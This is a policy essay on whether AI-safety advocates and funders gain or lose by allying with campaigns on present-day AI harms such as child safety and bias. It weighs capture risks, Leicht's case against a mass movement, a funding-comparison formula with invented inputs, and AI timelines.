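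The climate comparison supports this only in part. The essay's first explanation is that carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions presenting climate change as a left-wing cause. Those industries would have had the same motive even if every activist had talked only about climate change. AI companies also have a lot to lose, so activists' discipline alone won't keep the issue out of party politics.

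Zoning has nothing to do with AI, so the essay doesn't argue against work on deepfakes or chatbots. Its reasoning implies, though, that some present-day issues risk losing more political support than others. Child safety has support in both parties, while bias has become a left-wing issue in the United States, and Republicans attacked the Biden order partly for its civil rights provisions. One commenter argued that AI safety should join the left anyway, because people on the left pay attention to harms that are already happening. The essay's author replied that several Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, are also worried about AI, and that their party was in power.

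Opposition to AI could still become mainly a Democratic cause. The commentator Anton Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that Republican leaders would alienate donors and allies in the technology industry if they turned against AI, and that AI became a major issue while they were in power. Some evidence suggests that partisanship would be milder over AI than over climate. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political accounts of AI's economic effects in several countries. The accounts shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced support for extreme petitions.

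### Companies borrow the language

"Ethics washing" means talking about ethics to avoid binding limits, and "safetywashing" means doing the same with talk of safety. Thomas Metzinger called the EU's 2019 guidelines ethics washing after industry members of the expert group that wrote them had the term "red lines" removed. One example of what critics call safetywashing is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later, and the team had reportedly never received close to that share.

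Transformer reports that some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition in 2026 when they realised that OpenAI was funding it. They had presumably agreed with its stated goals but no longer trusted its purpose. Common Sense Media also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year for an institute on children's AI safety.

Company funding doesn't prove that a group has been captured. An institute funded by three rival companies might test all three strictly, and a company may sincerely want its competitors to follow a standard it already meets. But a group that depends on the companies it criticises will find it hard to convince anyone else that it hasn't been captured, which is one reason METR refuses company money.

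### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expects that a popular movement for AI safety would normally be captured. Most people who want AI regulated, Leicht observes, have reasons other than runaway systems. A movement large enough to matter would therefore have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and it would need simple claims to hold them together.

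The first difficulty is that safety demands keep changing. Members of a movement commit themselves to particular demands, and changing them can feel like a betrayal. But nobody knows yet which AI policies will be useful. In Leicht's view, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10^25 calculations, would be unworkable today. The EU's AI Act still uses the 10^25 figure, but the Commission can adjust it without a new law, while a movement would find it much harder to change its slogan.

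His comparison is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different reasons behind one demand, and UKIP, the party most identified with it, did badly in the years after the referendum. But the example helps him less than it seems to, because some of the support later moved to another issue, though one that was easy to explain. UKIP's former leader, Nigel Farage, went on to lead Reform UK, which campaigned mainly on immigration and topped British opinion polls for much of 2025.

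Success is also hard to measure. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see from the number of road deaths whether they were succeeding, but there is no such figure for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even do harm, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models to the public and uses them only internally.

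Leicht therefore expects easier, related causes to take over. Discrimination, inequality, the environment and anger at big companies all lend themselves to simpler demands, and if the leaders can't explain what to ask for on safety, members will turn to those causes instead. Legislators will have good reason to go along, because plenty of laws would satisfy voters who "want AI regulation" without making a catastrophe less likely.

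Finally, organised support looks manufactured. He argues that the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. A politician who hears from 5,000 campaigners cares less about their votes than about the millions who may feel the same way. If it emerges that safety donors recruited the 5,000, they are no longer evidence of wider concern, and officials may then dismiss real public concern as well. By Encode's account, professional organisers did help build the opposition before that vote, and their involvement didn't discredit it. But they were mostly connecting groups that already had members.

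Leicht also fears that the movement will damage the reputation of experts who never joined it. The Center for AI Safety faced a minor case of this in 2025. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words. In April 2026 police arrested a man after an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, and one can argue that organised protest gives angry people an alternative to violence.

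This doesn't rule out every alliance. Leicht recommends narrow organisations that speak for a particular group about its own concerns. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against sexual images of children, and he suggests similar groups for workers and artists. Their members already know what they want, so it is harder for a neighbouring cause to take them over, and if one group embarrasses itself, safety researchers needn't suffer for it.

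This is close to the capacity claim, since Leicht thinks such groups give AI safety political strength that lasts from one fight to the next. But his remedy has the same weakness he finds in mass movements. A youth group funded by safety donors, as Encode partly is, could look as manufactured as a crowd of protesters, unless its members would clearly hold the same opinions without the money.

### The case for joining in anyway

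Alex McCoy of Humans First calls this attitude "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that organised constituencies will shape the law. If people in AI safety stay away, he argued, the law will leave out their concerns. They will never match the industry's money, so they need allies who can give them power.

Sherman replies more bluntly that everyday worries are the "side roads" to the topic of extinction, and that people who refuse to take them are stuck. Transformer, citing the Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll, reports that extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A cause with so few committed supporters may lose little by joining a larger one.

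*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares two protests from early 2026. The London march drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day, so the gap in commitment is smaller than the gap in numbers, but the petition did stop the project. The study of political accounts of AI in several countries, however, found that these accounts made people less willing to take political action, so turning job losses into a party-political issue may not produce the crowds that McCoy hopes for.

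Leicht and his critics disagree most about what happens when a coalition wins only part of what safety advocates want. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the partners would settle for whatever pleased them all, such as a halt to construction in the United States, and leave the treaty for later. AI companies would then move their computers and operations to countries with weaker rules. In Leicht's view, such a pause is worse than none, because it uses up the political opportunity and makes AI harder to control.

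*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that some people who fear extinction would welcome any delay. It also calls it odd to expect a cause to be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence the details. It concludes that a movement against AI is coming whatever people in AI safety do, so they should join it and try to steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement is coming. He doubted that anyone could steer it precisely enough, and thought that people worried about extinction would mostly damage their own position by trying.

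The danger of capture depends partly on the policy. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht distinguishes between stopping a law and making one. The partners against pre-emption could have different reasons because they only had to agree to vote no. A treaty on advanced AI needs many exact provisions, and an ally who doesn't care about them will trade them away. Mandatory incident reporting probably falls in between, since a reporting law written for the wrong reasons can still produce useful reports. Leicht would keep policies that need exact provisions out of public view for a while so that experts can reach a compromise. He concedes that this delays the public's say, which troubles him.

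PauseAI UK guards against drift differently, by having its main demand in its name. It believes this protects the demand from the constant short-term temptation to water it down. The name does make it awkward for the group to drop the pause quietly, and newcomers know what they are joining. But it also ties the group to one policy, which is a problem if Leicht is right that the useful policies keep changing. Other people can also still decide what counts as a pause. The Sanders bill is a pause of a kind, and a safety group with "pause" in its name might find it hard to oppose a bad pause bill.

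### The complaint from the other side

People who work on present harms also fear capture by a stronger partner, which for them is AI safety. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists and effective altruists receive "outsized resources" and have moved their ideas, staff and money into politics. Their main example is a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich was then one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

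The example shows access, but no change in anyone's agenda. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the fellow arrived, and was an obvious choice for the role. The plan that the four senators published in 2024 contained much more about funding American AI research than about extinction. If anyone captured that process, it was more likely the technology industry.

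AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a related charge, that executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm their products do now. It contrasts them with the nuclear industry, which always played down its dangers. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such talk distracts the public, but a company could benefit from distracting regulators alone. Britain's AI Safety Institute stopped focusing on bias when the government turned it towards security in 2025, although ministers had their own political reasons for that change.

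Encode is the closest to a documented case. Someone who volunteered in 2020 to fight biased bail software might reasonably feel that work on frontier models had taken over the group. But Sneha Revanur attributes the change to the arrival of ChatGPT, which has nothing to do with donors, and Encode still works on child safety bills. It seems more likely that Encode changed its mind than that donors captured it, though it is unclear when the safety funding arrived and what happened to the work on bias.

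Donors can also reshape a field without changing any group in it. Research on foundation grants to the American civil rights movement found that the money mostly followed protests that had already begun, and went largely to moderate, professional organisations, which grew while others didn't. If safety donors did the same in AI, work on discrimination could shrink as a share of the field even if every organisation kept its original aim. The remedy would be more money for work on present harms, because the safety groups wouldn't have caused the shift.

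One count suggests that this hasn't gone far outside the United States and Britain. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, one mentioned "takeover" and less than 1% (at most 15) explicitly mentioned existential risks, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. A search for particular words misses anyone who described the same danger in other terms. Even so, concern about catastrophe is unlikely to have taken over the agenda of the organisations that wrote to the UN.

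### How often it happens, and how to notice early

Nobody seems to have counted how often a present-day issue takes over an alliance on AI. The evidence consists of examples, and people tend to remember the ones that suit their argument. Five efforts that touched both concerns have run long enough to judge: Encode, ControlAI, the two California bills, the fight over pre-emption and the London march. In none of them has a present-day issue clearly displaced the aim of preventing catastrophe. But five cases are too few to show that such takeovers are rare. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 45%, since at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no takeovers in five cases. They also aren't a random sample, because a safety group that lost its original aim years ago may no longer appear on anyone's list of safety groups.

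In a better study, researchers would record each partner's demands when a coalition forms, then compare them two or three years later with the coalition's published demands and any law it had helped to pass. Someone who knew neither the partners nor the result could judge which demands had survived.

An organisation can do the same for itself. The cases above suggest several signs, though each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

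| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The group's clauses are the first to go | Compare each draft with a list of demands written before joining | Opponents outside the coalition fought those clauses hardest |
| Partners won't define the shared word | Ask each partner for one thing that the word would forbid | They have agreed to differ, and say so in public |
| New sponsors all come from one party | Count sponsors by party at each stage | That party has just won a majority |
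| A company backs the demand but would have to change nothing | Compare the demand with what the company already does | It wants the same rule for its competitors |
| The group's work changes soon after a new grant | Compare the dates of grants, staff changes and publications | The leaders changed their minds first and then looked for money |
| Supporters ignore appeals about the original aim | Send the appeal to a random half of them and compare responses with earlier appeals | They have had too many appeals about everything |

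The list of demands is the most useful of these and takes almost no effort to write, but the group has to write it before joining. After working together for a year, people can easily persuade themselves that a lost clause never mattered much. The list should also include the loss that would make the group leave. For a safety group in the coalition against pre-emption, that might be the loss of a state's power to require outside audits of frontier models.

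## How should a funder or advocate compare the indirect route with direct work?

Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend on preventing AI catastrophe, and two groups apply for it. One campaigns for child safety on chatbots and expects to gain allies and experience that will later help against larger dangers. The other trains people to test models for dangerous capabilities. Even if the campaign would build some capacity, the foundation needs to know whether the training programme would build more. It can compare the two using a short formula based on the five premises of the capacity claim.

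### A formula for the comparison

Let one unit of capacity be whatever $1 million of direct work produces. The formula has seven inputs:

- *g* is the number of units the present-day work produces, counting only what would otherwise have been missing.
- *s* is the share of those units that lasts until people need it.
- *t* is the share of what lasts that fits the later task.
- *q* is the probability that another issue captures the effort.
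- *L* is the number of units lost if that happens, which can include capacity the group already had.
- *d* is the number of units that direct work produces, here 1 by definition.
- *r* is the share of the direct capacity that lasts.

For catastrophic risk alone, the indirect route wins only if

g·s·t − q·L > d·r

As an invented example, let s = 0.6, t = 0.4, q = 0.1, L = 0.5, d = 1 and r = 0.8. If g = 1.5, the campaign gives 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.31 units, compared with 0.80 for the training programme. If g = 4, the campaign gives more, at 0.91 units. The two are equal when g is about 3.5. The break-even value is this high because only 24% of what the campaign produces (0.6 × 0.4) both lasts and fits.

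The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the result.

| Input | Invented value | Indirect route wins at g = 1.5 if | Direct work wins at g = 4 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | impossible | s is below 0.53 |
| t | 0.4 | t is above 0.94 | t is below 0.35 |
| q | 0.1 | impossible | q is above 0.32 |
| L | 0.5 | impossible | L is above 1.6 |
| d | 1 | d is below 0.39 | d is above 1.14 |
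| r | 0.8 | r is below 0.31 | r is above 0.91 |

At g = 1.5, the risk of capture hardly matters, because the campaign would give only 0.36 units even without it. At g = 4, the campaign's lead is so narrow that a modest error in almost any input would reverse the result.

The most important inputs are g and t. If capacity from both routes lasts equally well and nobody fears capture, s and r cancel out, and the campaign is the better choice whenever g × t is greater than d. With d at 1 and t at 0.4, g has to be above 2.5.

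The formula covers only capacity for later use, so it omits immediate reductions in catastrophic risk. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws immediately protected California's bill on catastrophic risk, so the efforts behind that vote deserve credit even if the coalition never works together again. Direct work can also reduce risk immediately, for example by finding a dangerous fault in a model before its release. A funder should add these immediate benefits to the estimate for whichever route produces them.

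### How little anyone knows about the inputs

Nobody has measured g. In tests, Americans responded better to messages about children than to messages about extinction, which suggests that a child safety campaign would win more supporters for the same money. But supporters are only one kind of capacity, and the tests don't show whether the campaign would build one and a half times as much capacity as direct work or four times as much.

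Estimates of how long influence lasts are little better. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models when funders should spend, which requires a figure for how fast influence over AI development fades, whether it comes from personal connections or from laws. Cook guessed a half-life of 2.8 years, which would leave 61% of the influence after two years and 29% after five. On that guess, the invented s of 0.6 is about right for a need that arises in two years. But Cook's 90% interval for the half-life runs from about 12 weeks to 4.6 years, and Cook admits spending only five minutes on some of the inputs.

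Political science doesn't fill the gap. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a review of research from 1985 to 2023, focuses on why groups form or join coalitions, but s depends on what happens afterwards.

Fit varies so much that an average can mislead. t may be close to 1 for someone who has investigated break-ins by AI agents and close to 0 for an expert on deepfake law. A funder would do better to do the calculation separately for each asset a project is supposed to produce.

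None of the five AI efforts that have run long enough to judge is a clear case of capture, but the true rate could still be as high as 45%. If q were 0.45, the campaign's result at g = 4 would fall from 0.91 to 0.74, and direct work would be the better choice.

The figures for direct work are slightly better, though they are weak too. About 80% of the alumni of MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, now work in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, which happens to match the invented r. But the 446 fellows all took part within about four years, so many have had little time to leave the field, and some would have entered it anyway. MATS itself warns about a 2025 survey that asked alumni what the programme had done for them. Only 123 people answered, they chose whether to take part, and successful alumni were overrepresented.

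These uncertainties multiply. With invented but not extreme ranges of 1 to 6 for g, 0.3 to 0.8 for s and 0.1 to 0.7 for t, g × s × t could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3.4. The highest value is more than a hundred times the lowest.

Rough calculations can still be useful if a funder treats them as provisional. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains its practice in *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), with examples from global health and animal welfare. Staff try optimistic and pessimistic inputs and reduce the estimated benefit where others deserve credit. One charity had spent about $300,000 to raise $800,000 for other charities. Coefficient Giving subtracted 15% from the $800,000 because some of the money came from donors who already knew about effective giving, leaving $2.27 raised for each dollar spent.

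They also revise their estimates later. More than a year after funding a trial of a tuberculosis treatment, staff thought they should have put its chance of success at about 30% instead of 40%. They now expected the grant to bring the treatment forward by three years, up from one, but thought patients might wait 18 years for it, up from 8. These corrections were large even though tuberculosis has good statistics, so a forecast of political capacity deserves less confidence.

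### The benefit to people harmed today

A campaign that protects children does good whether or not it helps to prevent a catastrophe. A funder who cares about both should add that good as a separate term, *B*, valued in the same units as capacity. The campaign's total is then g·s·t − q·L + B. With g = 1.5, it falls 0.49 units short of direct work on catastrophe alone, so it wins overall if B is more than 0.49. Since $1 million of direct work leaves 0.8 lasting units, 0.49 units is what about $610,000 would buy. The funder has to decide whether the children's benefit is worth giving that up. (If the direct work also helps people today, its side needs a term of its own.)

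Keeping B separate prevents a common mistake. Someone who already has good reasons to fund child safety may look for a further reason in catastrophic risk, and then judge the evidence for it too kindly. The best project for children is unlikely to also be the best for preventing catastrophe. Suppose there are 100 possible projects, whose values for the two aims are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best project for children will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical project at preventing catastrophe, compared with about 2.5 for the best project for that aim. Choosing the best project for children is therefore much better for preventing catastrophe than choosing at random, but it gives up half of the possible gain.

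A funder with both aims can also divide the money and choose the best project for each.

### How much time is left

Capacity that takes five years to mature is worth little if governments and companies make the decisive choices within two. In November 2026, expectations about timing differed widely. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

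Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration of AI research would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the same acceleration above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows.

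A funder or advocate can include time in the formula by multiplying what each route produces by the chance that the decisive choices come after its capacity is ready. Suppose that on short timelines there is an 80% chance that those choices are more than a year away and a 25% chance that they are more than five years away. On long timelines, the chances are 95% and 75%. These figures are invented, but the first pair is roughly in line with Kokotajlo's view and the second with Erdil's. The other inputs are unchanged.

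| Route | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work, ready in one year | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Present-day work with g = 4, ready in one year | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Present-day work with g = 4, ready in five years | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The slow campaign does worse than direct work on both timelines. To match it, the campaign would need a g of about 4.5 on long timelines and 11.5 on short ones. The fast campaign does better than direct work on both, so short timelines are a reason to avoid slow projects, whether or not they deal with present harms. A programme that puts students through a doctorate in AI safety has the same problem as the slow campaign.

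Some work on present-day harms builds capacity quickly. Encode took about a year to gain allies it could call on, whereas the landmine campaigners took a decade to build their reputation. A funder who expects the decisive choices in two years could also look for groups that already have the needed capacity. Paying an established child safety group's lawyer to work on a bill about powerful models takes months, rather than the years needed to found a new group that might eventually have such a lawyer.

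The decisive political choices may also come well before the technology. Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 might still think that Congress will decide in 2027 whether state AI laws can stand, and capacity that matures in 2031 would come too late to affect that vote.

Acting early has advantages that the table leaves out. Cook and Corlouer expect influence to become more expensive as more people compete for it, and Cook guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015. But influence bought early fades. With a half-life of 2.8 years, buying it five years ahead makes sense only if the price would otherwise rise to about 3.5 times its current level, or more if the money could have earned interest. It is also hard to know years ahead what kind of influence people will need. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) calls this problem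 nearsightedness and weighs it against the benefits of early work, such as helping a field to grow.

Models of how fast to spend disagree widely. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, Cook and Corlouer's best guess is that funders should spend about 25–35% of their capital each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. Its author expects the model to be wrong.

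Coefficient Giving is already acting on the possibility of short timelines. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. The funder believes organisations benefit more from money now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Direct work can evidently start fast, though a new institute needs time before it produces anything.

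### Direct work only

Working only on catastrophic risk makes most sense when time is short and a few companies or officials will make the decisive choices. It also suits tasks that need rare technical skills. METR gained inside access to Anthropic through its work on dangerous capabilities and did not need a record of work on bias or deepfakes.

Early direct work can also build capacity. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving says it began by funding training programmes and small research centres when AI safety was a tiny field, and that some of them later became its most important grantees. So even if work on present-day harms builds capacity, as its advocates claim, that alone is no reason to prefer it to direct work.

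The case for direct work weakens as more money goes into it. If Cook's guess about research spending is right, the near-tripling of Coefficient Giving's budget would cut what the next dollar buys by about half. If d fell from 1 to 0.48 as a result, direct work would give 0.38 units, only a little more than the campaign's 0.31 at g = 1.5. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them. If people are the scarcer resource, a funder should compare what each route yields per skilled person. A child safety campaign staffed by people who would never have joined a safety laboratory would then take very little away from direct work.

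Working alone has a political disadvantage, however. *The Logic of Brokerage*, a study based on a survey of about 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries, builds on earlier findings that a single group is unlikely to change policy and may have more effect by joining others. A safety group that has worked only with laboratories may have no allies to help it oppose a bad bill.

### Separate groups that join on particular bills

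Groups can instead keep their own staff, money and aims, and cooperate when they want a vote to go the same way. This costs much less than running a campaign on present harms. A safety group that spends a tenth of its budget on allies gives up about 0.08 units of direct capacity. The alliance is worthwhile if it adds more capacity than the group gives up and expects to lose through capture. Most of what an ally contributes, such as a children's charity's reputation, already exists.

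Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) calls single-issue alliances "coalitions of convenience". They suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination, and their members don't have to share many beliefs. The fight against pre-emption fits this description well, because the groups needed a no vote within days and could set aside their disagreements about extinction.

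The approach works best when partners want to stop something or want the same clause, and when a partner brings strengths the safety group lacks. It works less well for a treaty or law that depends on exact technical provisions. The Public Welfare Foundation's companion report on how coalitions form (2025) cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. A safety group among unions and children's charities may therefore have to give up more than they do, but it can leave with its staff and reputation mostly intact.

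### One organisation for both concerns

A single organisation makes sense when the same people can work on both present-day harms and catastrophe prevention with little extra training. Investigating accidents involving AI agents is the obvious example. It also helps if there is enough time for one concern to strengthen the other, and if the leaders care about both for their own sake, so that officials have no hidden motive to discover. A single organisation can also make sense in a small country with few donors, where two might each be too small to hire a lawyer.

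Capture does more damage in a single organisation than in a coalition. If the present-day issue takes over a coalition, the safety group can leave, but if it takes over the organisation, the staff, donors and name go with it. Raising L from 0.5 to 2 in the worked example, with everything else unchanged, lowers the result at g = 4 from 0.91 to 0.76, just below the result for direct work. Child safety can also take over without anyone intending it, because it has more frequent deadlines and news stories. A separate budget and a named person for each concern would make that easier to notice.

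### Records that would test the claim

Most of these inputs are unknown because nobody has kept the right records. A funder could require a few of them as a condition of a grant:

- **Capacity before and after.** The group lists its allies, skilled staff and contacts in government when the grant starts and again when it ends. Applicants whom the funder narrowly turned down make the same lists, for a small payment, which gives a rough estimate of what would have happened anyway.
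- **Where staff go.** The funder asks everyone who worked on the project what they are doing one, two and five years later.
- **Which allies return.** The group records whom it asked to support a second bill on a different subject, and who agreed. It has to include the refusals, because a list of partners who came back can make any coalition look loyal.
- **Which demands survive.** The group reports which items on its original list of demands reached the final law.
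- **Each use of an asset.** When a contact or skill from the earlier work helps against catastrophic risk, someone notes the date and asks the official or researcher concerned where else they could have got the same help.
- **Time spent on allies' issues.** This is the cost of cooperation, and groups rarely count it.

A funder can classify where staff go using categories from research on activists. Simiti describes a scheme by the sociologist Catherine Corrigall-Brown that separates people who persist, transfer to another cause, pause, or leave for good. Those who transfer matter most here, but the funder also needs to know which cause they chose, because an organiser who moves from deepfakes to housing takes that capacity out of AI work.

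Direct projects should keep the same records, so that the funder has something to compare its estimates of g, s and t with. The funder should also write down its own guesses before making each grant, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a modest result was what everyone had hoped for.

One funder may have too few records to tell whether joint campaigns win later support for work on catastrophic risk. Suppose 40% of allies from joint campaigns support a later bill on catastrophic risk, compared with 20% of similar groups that had never worked with the safety group. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 80 groups of each kind, and more if the allies came from a few coalitions whose members tended to act alike. Several funders would have to pool their records and agree in advance on what counts as support.

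Anyone who expects the decisive choices about AI within two years can't wait for records of what staff are doing five years later. A funder in a hurry should start by looking at whether allies return for a second bill, which can become clear within a single legislative session.
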